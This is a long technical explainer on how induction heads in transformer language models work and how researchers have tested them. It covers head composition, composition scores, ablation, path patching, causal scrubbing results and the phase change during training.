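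The head's one flaw appears at C, which has no earlier copy. All the scores there are 0, so the head spreads its attention evenly and raises all four logits by 1. According to Elhage and colleagues, trained induction heads attend to the start marker in such cases and do nothing. We can imitate this by adding 2 to START's score and making START's value zero. START then gets 0.71 of the attention at C, and B still gets 0.93 at the last A.

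### Composition through queries, keys and values

A head reads from the residual stream through three matrices, so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines each by which matrix reads from a part of the stream that an earlier head affects: W_Q in Q-composition, W_K in K-composition, and W_V in V-composition. The circuit above uses K-composition.

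Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair behaves like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, A² A¹ (the superscripts number the heads), and its OV circuit is the product W_OV² W_OV¹.

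Suppose two heads in successive layers each give 0.9 of their attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one. Their virtual head gives 0.81 to the token two positions back, 0.18 to the previous token and 0.01 to the current one. Similarly, a head that finds the previous clause and a head that finds a clause's subject could together find the subject of the previous clause.

Virtual heads, each formed by two heads in different layers, are plentiful and can be small. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 such pairs. A set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example of a small virtual head, using two previous-token heads that each copy four numbers. One of the four that the second head copies has already been moved by the first, so the pair uses seven eighths of its capacity to look one token back and one eighth to look two back. An ordinary head has to use the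 same attention pattern for its whole capacity.

The effect of Q- and K-composition passes through the softmax, so they don't reduce to virtual heads, but the attention scores before the softmax can still be expanded into paths. In a model with 12 heads per layer, the residual stream entering layer 1 is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of layer 0's 12 heads. Each score is the product of a query-side vector and a key-side vector, which both have these 13 parts, so it expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term uses only the embeddings, 12 involve Q-composition alone, 12 involve K-composition alone and 144 involve both.

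The simplest induction head depends on one of the K-composition terms. If i is the querying position and the earlier head attends perfectly to the previous token, this term of the score for position j is

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}

where t_i and t_{j−1} stand for the current token and the token before position j. The matrix in brackets is the one whose diagonal Olsson and colleagues add up to test for prefix matching, here with a single earlier head.

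### Measuring composition in a trained model

To find heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied their weight matrices together and measured the size of the product. Their score for K-composition is

‖W_QK^later W_OV^earlier‖ / (‖W_QK^later‖ ‖W_OV^earlier‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Q-composition they used the transpose of W_QK, and for V-composition they replaced W_QK with the later head's W_OV. They then subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

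In the hand-built circuit, the induction head's W_QK has four entries of 5, so its norm is 10. The previous-token head's W_OV has four entries of 1 and a norm of 2. Their product has four entries of 5 and a norm of 10, so the K-composition score is 10 / (10 × 2) = 0.5. The Q- and V-composition scores are 0, because the induction head's queries and values don't use the last four numbers. Random matrices of this size would score about 1/√8, or 0.35. Subtracting this baseline gives adjusted scores of 0.15 for K-composition and −0.35 for the other two. Most heads in the team's trained model also composed much less than random matrices would.

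In 2021, the team analyzed a two-layer attention-only model and found that the only significant composition was between a single head in layer 0 and the keys of several heads in layer 1. The layer-0 head attended mainly to the previous token and somewhat to the current token and the one two back. Most of the other heads seemed to take no part in composition, and the team thought of them as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

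The researchers then examined the connected heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, because an idle head often attends to a position with a very short value vector. The layer-1 heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token, for example within the names "Dursley" and "Potters". Because a familiar paragraph is weak evidence, the team also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

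The figure of the connections was wrong because the team's own library for multiplying matrices had a bug, as Olah explained in a correction added to the paper. To save time, the library replaced a product AB with the smaller BA, which has the right eigenvalues but not the right Frobenius norm. For example, if A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), AB is a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1, so its norm is 1, but BA is the number 0.

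For K-composition, the library should have computed the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. In some cases it moved W_Q^T to the other end, next to the earlier head's W_V. The norm of this misordered product is large only if the later head's keys use what the earlier head wrote and its queries use the same kind of information that the earlier head copied. An induction head meets both conditions, since it compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty score was therefore good at detecting induction, but it missed connections where only the keys met their condition.

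In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but more composition appears elsewhere. Most notably, two of the induction heads also use a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The description of a single head feeding all the others was therefore too simple even for the model it was based on.

The bug did not affect the team's conclusion about virtual heads, which they had tested in a different way. They ran the model several times with frozen attention patterns. In one run, they saved the heads' outputs but kept them out of the residual stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. The heads had computed these outputs from the embeddings alone, so this run included the effects of all individual heads but no virtual heads. Restoring the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly.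 Because the attention patterns were frozen, the test did not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) report in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a composition score can miss a connection even when it is computed correctly. The score gives most weight to the directions that a matrix stretches most, so a few of them can dominate it. It also changes substantially when a library folds and centres the weights, as TransformerLens does by default.

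Their alternative ignores the size of the weights. It measures how much the directions an earlier head can write to overlap with those a later head can read from, by summing the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets. The result ranges from 0, for no overlap, to the dimension of the head. In the hand-built circuit it would be 4, the maximum, because the previous-token head writes to exactly the four numbers that the induction head's keys use.

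Both measures were tested on the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads in `attn-only-2l`. The new measure was high for the links from both previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two links and was noisier overall.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures of key links had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs of heads, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selecting pairs that way causes some of this drop, but the choice of measure still matters most for the strongest links. The new measure also has a drawback, because it counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as one it uses heavily.

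### Do the weights match and copy?

A high composition score shows that two heads are connected, but not what the connection does. If the account of induction is right, the matching matrix, W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E, should give higher scores to pairs of identical tokens, and the induction head's full OV circuit should copy tokens. In the hand-built circuit, these two matrices are 5 times and 4 times the identity matrix, respectively.

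Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix by how positive its eigenvalues were, the same statistic they used to find copying heads. When they plotted every head by its results for matching and copying, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner, with strongly positive eigenvalues for both.

They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition, and the matching matrix is itself the K-composition term. They answered that K-composition can be large without being positive. Reversing the sign of W_QK in the hand-built circuit leaves the composition score at 0.5 but changes the eigenvalues from 5 to −5. The last A would then give B a score of −5 and only 0.2% of its attention. Selecting heads for high K-composition also didn't require their OV circuits to be positive.

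This answer is good and still holds despite the bug, because the faulty norm also ignores the sign. It doesn't show how much of the heads' behaviour the account explains, which later tests such as causal scrubbing address more directly.

In a small enough model, researchers can inspect the whole mechanism without summary statistics. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions. Its task was to read a list of items and their labels, then give the label of one item.

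They rewrote the weights so that each row and column stood for a token, a position or something a head had copied. In the first layer, the largest entries connected each position to the one before it. In the second layer, they connected each token to copies of the same token that the first head made. The output layer then predicted the token that the second head retrieved. Apart from some noise, the trained circuit matched the hand-built one. However, the model had only this task, so its two heads weren't needed for anything else.

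### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens and positions themselves. Muşat and colleagues write that B and the second A "initially have no shared information". Nothing at B's position indicates that A came before it.

The right prediction after the text A B C D A is B, and after C B A D A it is D. B and D are in the same positions in both texts, so a single head at the last A gives each of them the same score in both. Its attention to B relative to D therefore can't depend on which of them followed the earlier A.

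Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Alice can send a message. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must contain at least as many bits as her list.

Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1, and Bob wants the second. They write the text "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?", where her bits are the second, fourth and sixth symbols. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. After the final question mark, a model that can do induction must output the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the one Bob wants.

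If the model has only one layer, Alice can help Bob compute this output with a short message. Each head's output is a weighted average, so for each head she only has to send her tokens' average value and their total weight. With h heads, width m and p bits of precision, the message takes about h × m × p bits, so h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the text. This method fails with two layers, because the vectors at Alice's positions can already contain Bob's symbols before the second layer. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

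The evidence that one-layer toy models don't learn induction comes from training them. The proof alone doesn't rule it out for the models researchers train, which have 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers. For these models, h × m × p is about 147,000, well above their context length of 2,048 tokens.

Bietti and colleagues trained models on text in which certain characters always had the same successor within a sequence, but a different one in each new sequence. After the first occurrence, a two-layer model predicted the successor correctly more than 99% of the time if these characters were always the same, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer model was correct about 55% of the time.

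In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers on web text and measured how much repeating a random sequence improved the models' predictions. Repetition barely helped the one-layer model, but in the two-layer model it raised the log-probability of the right token by 3.46, making that token about 32 times as probable. One layer is enough for induction only if the architecture builds in part of the mechanism, as in the "smeared-key" models of Olsson and colleagues, which mix each key with the one before it.

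### Pointer arithmetic

Q-composition can produce the same prediction if the first head copies a position instead of a token. In START A B C A, a duplicate-token head at the last A attends to the first A and copies its position vector, for position 1. The induction head rotates this vector one step forward, to position 2, and uses it as a query, which best matches the position vector at B.

This forward step is the same kind of rotation that a previous-token head can use, but in the opposite direction. With a frequency w, the score for position j is cos(w(2 − j)), which is largest at j = 2. This method is known as pointer arithmetic in the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, because it treats a position as an address and adds one to it.

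*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the two versions side by side:

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Head in layer 0 | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| What it copies | The identity of the first A | The position of the first A |
| Where it writes | At B | At the last A |
| What the induction head looks for | A position whose predecessor was A | The position after the first A |

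The duplicate-token head has to avoid attending to the current token, which always matches itself. In the exercises, half of the head's query and key is used to match the token, and the other half lowers the score of the current position.

The two mechanisms also differ when a token has several earlier copies. A duplicate-token head that divides its attention between copies at positions 1 and 7 writes the average of their position vectors. After rotation, this average matches positions 2 and 8, but only about half as strongly as a single copy would match its target. With K-composition, the previous-token head records each earlier copy separately, at the position after it, so the matches don't weaken one another.

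Pointer arithmetic requires position vectors that the value matrix can read, so it can't occur in rotary models or in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. GPT-2 meets this condition, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some of its induction heads use pointer arithmetic.

### Matching more than one token

The simplest induction head matches only one token, which is often not enough. In the earlier example, the text contains "the cat sat" and "my cat ran", then ends with "the cat". To predict "sat" rather than "ran", the head must also match "the".

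The induction head needs information from two positions. At the final "cat", a previous-token head has already added "the", which the induction head can use in its query. At "sat", a head that looks two tokens back has also added "the", which the induction head can use in its key. Comparing the two requires one of the terms that combine Q- and K-composition. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this is why some two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token. The extra link in their corrected figure is consistent with this explanation.

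Farrell tested longer matches in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, using TransformerLens' two-layer attention-only model. His basic text was A X B … C X D … A X, where the letters stand for random tokens. A head that matched only X would have no reason to choose B over D. He then put more shared tokens between A and B, and the same ones between C and D, so that the model had to look further back to tell the two apart:

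| Sequence length | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit of B minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no shared token) | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

With sequences of three tokens, the model gave B five times the probability of D. B's advantage shrank as the distance grew and disappeared at six. The test is slightly biased towards D, because D comes later in the text and the induction head attends a little more to later positions.

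The limit matches the four- or five-token reach of head 0.0, the "look-back-two" head from Farrell's other post. To see which heads mattered, Farrell changed the last A to C, so that D became the right answer, and then restored one head's original output at a time. Induction head 1.6 mattered at every length. For sequences of three tokens, previous-token head 0.3 and head 0.0 both mattered. For four and five tokens, head 0.0 was the most important head in layer 0, and the previous-token head mattered less. At those lengths, the token just before the current one is the same in both sequences, so it can't help to choose between them.

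Head 0.0 may record which tokens were nearby without recording their order. Farrell tested this with a text in which the token X was followed twice by B and twice by Y. The three tokens before B were A, Y, X, and the text ended with the same three in the order Y, A, X. The model still preferred B to Y by 5.61 logits. Farrell does not treat this as conclusive, but it suggests that the circuit is not very sensitive to order.

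A single head can preserve order if it gives each distance a different weight. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can match any fixed number of preceding tokens exactly. The construction uses weights proportional to powers of three, so with two tokens the nearer gets 1/4 and the further gets 3/4. "Cat sat" becomes 3/4 "cat" plus 1/4 "sat", and "sat cat" becomes 3/4 "sat" plus 1/4 "cat". Equal weights would give the same average for both. The construction also relies on MLPs and layer normalisation, and a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

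Catruna and Radoi found a related circuit in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The mask gives an induction head at that position no useful token for its query, so heads in layer 0 copy into each position the tokens to its left and right. The induction heads then use both Q- and K-composition to compare the neighbours of the mask with the neighbours of each possible source.

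These models also have weaker layer-0 heads that attend two positions away. Compared with text without repetition, the log-probability of the right token was 2.28 higher when one neighbour on each side of the mask matched the source, and 4.29 higher when two on each side matched. Further matches added almost nothing. Removing one of the heads that attend two positions away lowered the model's score by only 0.4 to 0.7, compared with about 2 for a head that attends to an immediate neighbour. The researchers attribute the benefit of the second neighbour to sharper attention, since a longer match makes the right source stand out more from the rest of the text.

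## Do experiments confirm the two-head account?

Experiments confirm both heads' roles, but the two-head account leaves out much of the information that induction heads use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account in a two-layer model and found that the account explained 35% of what the induction heads contributed to a selected set of predictions. An account that included more heads and more tokens explained 86%.

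### Removing a head

The simplest experiment is ablation. Setting a head's output to zero shows whether the model uses the head, but not what for, and the zero itself can disrupt later layers. Suppose a head writes 4 in some direction on half of all texts and 6 on the other half, and later heads work properly only if the value is near 5. Zeroing the output disrupts those heads, even if the difference between 4 and 6 means nothing. Mean ablation always writes 5, which is safer but removes the normal variation. Resampling ablation inserts the head's output from a random other text, so the value is still 4 or 6 but unrelated to the current text. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scrubbing*, prefer resampling because researchers usually want to know whether a head supplies relevant information, not whether the model could run without it.

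Removing a head can also change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues separate this effect from the others by setting one head's output to zero while making every head use its attention pattern from a run with no head removed.

In the hand-built circuit for START A B C A, the effect of removing the previous-token head depends on whether the attention patterns are fixed. If they aren't, the induction head's keys all become zero. At the last A, it spreads its attention evenly over five positions and raises A's logit by 1.6 and B's by 0.8, because A occupies two of the positions. If the patterns are fixed, removing the same head has no effect, and B's logit still rises by 3.9. Ablation with fixed patterns therefore can't detect K-composition, the link that the two-head account depends on.

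### In-context learning without induction heads

Olsson and colleagues used the fixed-pattern method for their main results, which cover more than 50,000 ablations in small models. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Induction heads form during a phase change early in training, and from then until training ended, they accounted for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models.

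Removing most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. This can happen even when the model's predictions get worse, because in-context learning is measured as the difference between two losses. For example, if the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the improvement is 0.4. Removing a head that predicts common phrases might raise these losses to 3.3 and 2.75, which increases the improvement to 0.55. The loss rises less at the 500th token because by then the induction heads can copy some of the phrases that the removed head used to predict.

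The researchers removed one head at a time, so they could have underestimated the importance of heads that have the same effect. If two heads both raise the right token's logit, either may be enough, and the final layer normalisation can hide the loss of one by rescaling what remains. In models with MLPs, in-context learning could also depend on interactions between MLPs and heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard their ablations as conclusive only for small attention-only models.

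"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its largest models. The compute needed to test every head this way grows with roughly the 4/3 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

### Replacing a head's attention with an ideal pattern

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more specific test in a comment published with the paper. His team had trained two-layer attention-only models, which often had one previous-token head and one induction head. The team replaced a head's attention scores with those of an idealised version instead of removing the head.

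The idealised previous-token head attended only to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the difference in loss between the intact model and one without the head. For example, if removing the head raised the loss by 0.100, idealising its attention would raise it by only 0.001. The head's attention to other tokens evidently contributes almost nothing.

For the induction head, the team used a simple rule in which the head attends to the first token and to any token that follows an exact copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter must come from attention that neither rule describes.

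The team also found the expected K-composition between the two heads in the weights. But the replacement test didn't depend on that connection, because it supplied the induction head's attention directly.

### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching inserts a value from a run on another text. Its other names include "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Because the researcher chooses the second text, the test can be much more specific than ablation.

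Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give an example from GPT-2 small. After "The organization estimates that 50-", and the same prompt with other numbers, the model predicted another number with a probability of 88.1%. Adding random noise to the number in head 5.6's input lowered this to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. They guess that the head helps detect that a number is present, whatever its value.

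Patching between two texts can't show how a model uses information that they share. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), one task requires a model to repeat a variable name. Both prompts in each pair use the same name, so patching between them misses the part of the model that copies it. Farrell's test of longer matches has the same limitation. The previous-token head mattered less when both candidate sequences had the same token before the current one, but the head may still have been contributing.

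Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component. To test whether an induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head, researchers need to change that head's output only where it feeds into those keys, which path patching allows. A study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects introduced a simple version of path patching, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended it to any set of paths.

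The method first writes out the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. If f₀ and f₁ are the two layers and x is the embedded text, the final residual stream is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

There are four copies of x, which we can number:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If we replace only x₃ with another text, we change what layer 1 receives from layer 0 but not layer 0's direct effect on the output. If the predictions stay the same, layer 1 doesn't need layer 0's output on these texts. The same method works for individual heads and for their queries, keys and values.

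Causal scrubbing also tests what a value represents. If a head's output represents only whether a number is even, we should be able to swap its output on 4 for its output on 8. The researcher specifies which parts of the model matter and what each represents. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output, replacing each important value with one from a random text that should be equivalent under the researcher's explanation. Unimportant values can come from any text. If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same after all these replacements are made together.

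Causal scrubbing needs other texts with the required property, and sometimes there aren't any. Chan and colleagues point out that probably only one web text has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

### Testing the textbook account

The Redwood team applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They looked at attention patterns and identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. The model used Shortformer's scheme, which keeps position vectors out of the values.

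The experiment tested only predictions made after certain tokens. A token was included if bigram statistics predicted the next token better, on average, when adjusted for what had followed that token earlier in the text. Selection did not depend on whether induction gave the right answer in each individual case, so the experiment also tested how the model determines when to use induction.

On these predictions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the team scrubbed the two induction heads entirely, running them on an unrelated text and everything else on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation's score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it recovers, so one that does no better than scrubbing the heads scores 0%.

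The textbook account makes a separate prediction for each of the induction heads' three inputs:

- The values need only the embedding of the attended token. The team replaced layer 0's contribution to the values with its output on the unrelated text, which left 90% of the gap recovered.
- The queries need only the embedding of the current token. The equivalent test recovered 51%.
- The keys need only what head 0.0 copies from the previous position. The team took this head's attention pattern, and whatever it copied from other positions, from the unrelated text. They did the same for the other layer-0 heads' whole contribution to the keys. This recovered 79%.

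Making all three changes at once recovered only 35%, equivalent to a loss of about 0.194. The Redwood team had asked some of the researchers who proposed the account in the induction heads paper to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

### Four refinements, and a fifth

The team then added information that the textbook account leaves out:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
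|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All layer-0 heads, with typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Three recent tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Actual attention of four layer-0 heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of these heads simplified, the fourth typical again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

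In every row, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Three approximations that each seem tolerable can therefore combine into a poor explanation.

The first refinement includes the other layer-0 heads. Many of them attend substantially to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. During training, the induction heads' weights could adapt to these copies as well as to the original embedding. The team still took the attention patterns from the unrelated text, so this version includes the heads' usual effect but not how their attention changes with the input.

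The second allows longer matches by letting queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. Three tokens was the smallest number that captured nearly all of the effect.

The third deals with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to copies of the current token wherever they occur. At the last " Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to that token and every earlier " Democratic". Since a layer-0 head in this model has only token embeddings to copy, attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. But the copies are in different places in every text, so when the team borrowed an attention pattern from another text, much of the attention landed on unrelated words. Restoring the real patterns of these three heads and the previous-token head raised the combined figure to 91%.

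That version fits well but explains less, because it doesn't restrict where those four heads attend. The fourth refinement makes a specific claim about the queries, that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act as if they always attended to the current token. The team split each head's output into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token and a remainder, then took the remainder from the unrelated text. The figure for queries fell only from 98% to 97%, so the claim is nearly right. The combined figure fell to 86% because the previous-token head's pattern again came from another text, which made the keys less accurate.

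These results suggest that the induction heads in Baker and colleagues' model may use the output of the current-token head, which Baker and colleagues placed in the induction circuit, to help recognise a token.

The fifth refinement, described in an appendix, produced the 89% figure in the introduction to the team's detailed write-up. The previous-token head sometimes attends to a token other than the previous one. In "I've", the token "ve" attends to "I" instead of the apostrophe, and a full stop often attends to itself. The team used a few such rules to sort positions into "typical" and "atypical", and borrowed attention only from positions of the same type. This raised the figure for keys from 91% to 94%. The team acknowledged that the rules were crude, since the head attends to different places in different exceptions.

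### Why 99% and 35% don't conflict

The replication's 99% measures how well exact previous-token attention can replace one head's attention while the rest of the model, including all the other layer-0 heads, runs normally. The textbook account's 35% instead measures how well the induction heads work when they lose every input that the account leaves out.

A head can do one job almost perfectly and still supply only part of the information a later head uses. The two percentages also have different denominators. The 99% is a share of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head, while the 35% is a share of the loss caused by scrubbing two induction heads on selected tokens.

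The replication's 65% for the induction head seems closer to the second question, but it doesn't answer that question either. The test replaces the head's attention with the output of a rule and doesn't examine how the model computes that attention. A model could follow the rule closely by using many heads that the textbook account ignores.

This distinction has caused confusion in later work. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that Anthropic first defined these heads by their mechanism in two-layer models, and then by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head with high scores for prefix matching and copying meets the second definition, but it may not use the two-head mechanism, and it may do things other than induction on ordinary text.

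### A second test with path patching

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the same account on what appears to be the same model, with the same three heads. They used 100,000 held-out web texts and included every token, not only those where induction usually helps. The textbook account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Including all the layer-0 heads' outputs at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and allowing three-token matches raised it to 55.2%.

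Much of what remained came from head 1.5. The researchers coloured each word in a news article by how much their explanation changed its loss, and noticed that the patched model was worse at predicting repeated names such as "Newport" and "Batiste", even when the preceding words gave induction nothing to match. They proposed that the head also performs what they call parroting, in which it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that often recur and makes them more likely to appear again. This needs no match with the current token. When they let the head's keys use the attended token itself, the figure rose to 73.5%.

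The three-token version explained 76% on the tokens the earlier Redwood experiment had selected, but only 46% on repeats of less common tokens and 44% on all tokens. (The figure for all tokens is 44% here rather than 55.2%, evidently because this comparison uses a different baseline.) The induction account's apparent failure on ordinary text is therefore partly a failure to describe what else the heads do.

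The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because causal scrubbing compared average losses, while path patching averaged the absolute change in loss on each token. Suppose an explanation raises the loss by 0.2 on one token and lowers it by 0.2 on another. The average loss stays the same, so the first measure gives a perfect score, while the second records an error of 0.2 on both tokens. Such decreases in loss occur in real text. In a passage where "Newport Folk" had already appeared, the intact model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the actual word was "Jazz". The patched model had a lower loss because it was less capable of induction.

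### How far to trust the percentages

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) built small programs whose workings they knew and used causal scrubbing to test false explanations of them. One program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One false explanation is that this number doesn't matter. To test it, scrubbing replaces the number with 1 or −1 at random, which leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%.

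Such cancellation is most likely when a model makes many errors, because a wrong explanation can then improve some predictions while damaging others. The next word can rarely be predicted with certainty, so the risk applies to language models. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples, not just the average. In a discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, readers considered letting an opponent add further claims to an explanation and keeping the worst result, which would catch the examples in the post.

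An incomplete explanation can also score highly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of five identical components that determine a result by majority vote. Three are enough to decide it, so an explanation that names only three scores 100%. Their measure shows whether the named paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. Ablation has the opposite weakness here, because removing any one of the five doesn't change the result, which might suggest that none of them matters.

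Later work has mostly used less demanding tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to find, but even these circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. The researchers used mean ablation instead because they found even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions much harder to meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still lists causal scrubbing among the popular ways to check a circuit, alongside newer scores and benchmarks for comparing methods. It warns that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases.

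Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, wrote in a later review of *Causal Scrubbing* that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that such results led his team to give up interpretability research within months. He thinks few people adopted the method partly because it rightly makes their explanations look bad. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. One person replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test.

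## When do these heads form in training, and why?

In most language models, induction heads form early in training, within a short window when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text. The timing depends on the batch size and the context length, and whether the heads form at all depends on how much the training text repeats itself. According to theories based on toy models, the heads form suddenly because each part of the circuit is of little use until the others work.

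### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer attention-only models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the in-context gain (loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th) was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and then stayed there. Because nats use natural logarithms, a gain of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

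Induction heads and a bump in the loss curve appeared during the same period of training. The curve otherwise flattens steadily, but at the bump it briefly gets steeper. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump, and little improvement in in-context learning.

The models' predictions of individual tokens changed as they would if induction heads had formed. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

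The same change occurred when the team trained small models on books alone. No scheduled adjustment to the training settings seemed to cause it. In the small models, however, it came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlapped with the rise in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion.

Olsson and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about the timing evidence. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, taken at doubling intervals. For models of up to 16 layers, three consecutive snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the second was inside the window. There may also be a shared cause, since models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result. The constant gain of 0.4 nats could also hide later changes. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the same gain from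 a lower starting point may need additional mechanisms.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In these "smeared-key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own number α, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

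In the text START A B C A again, suppose that A's query scores 5 against A's key and 0 against the others. With ordinary keys, the last A would attend to the two As. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key at B is one fifth B's own key and four fifths A's, so B scores 4. Each A scores 1, and START and C score 0. B then gets 88% of the last A's attention without a previous-token head.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it sooner than unmodified ones. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers changed one thing and the in-context gain changed with it. A general ability to combine layers can't explain the result in a model that has only one. The experiment is less informative about large models, because it shows that induction is enough to produce the gain, but other mechanisms could contribute in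 models with many more heads.

### Weights as associative memories

None of this explains how training finds a circuit whose parts depend on one another. Bietti and colleagues studied this using their two-layer model and text in which each "trigger" character is followed by the same character throughout a sequence. They treated each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors.

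To store the pair u₁ → v₁, one adds the matrix v₁u₁ᵀ to the weights. If the matrix also contains v₂u₂ᵀ, multiplying it by u₁ gives v₁(u₁·u₁) + v₂(u₂·u₁). When the u vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, this is approximately v₁. An induction circuit needs three such memories:

| Weights | Pairs stored | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 0 | Each position and the one before it | Attend to the previous token |
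| Attention, layer 1 | Each token and the previous-token head's copy of it | Find the earlier match |
| Output, layer 1 | Each token's value and the same token's logit | Copy the attended token |

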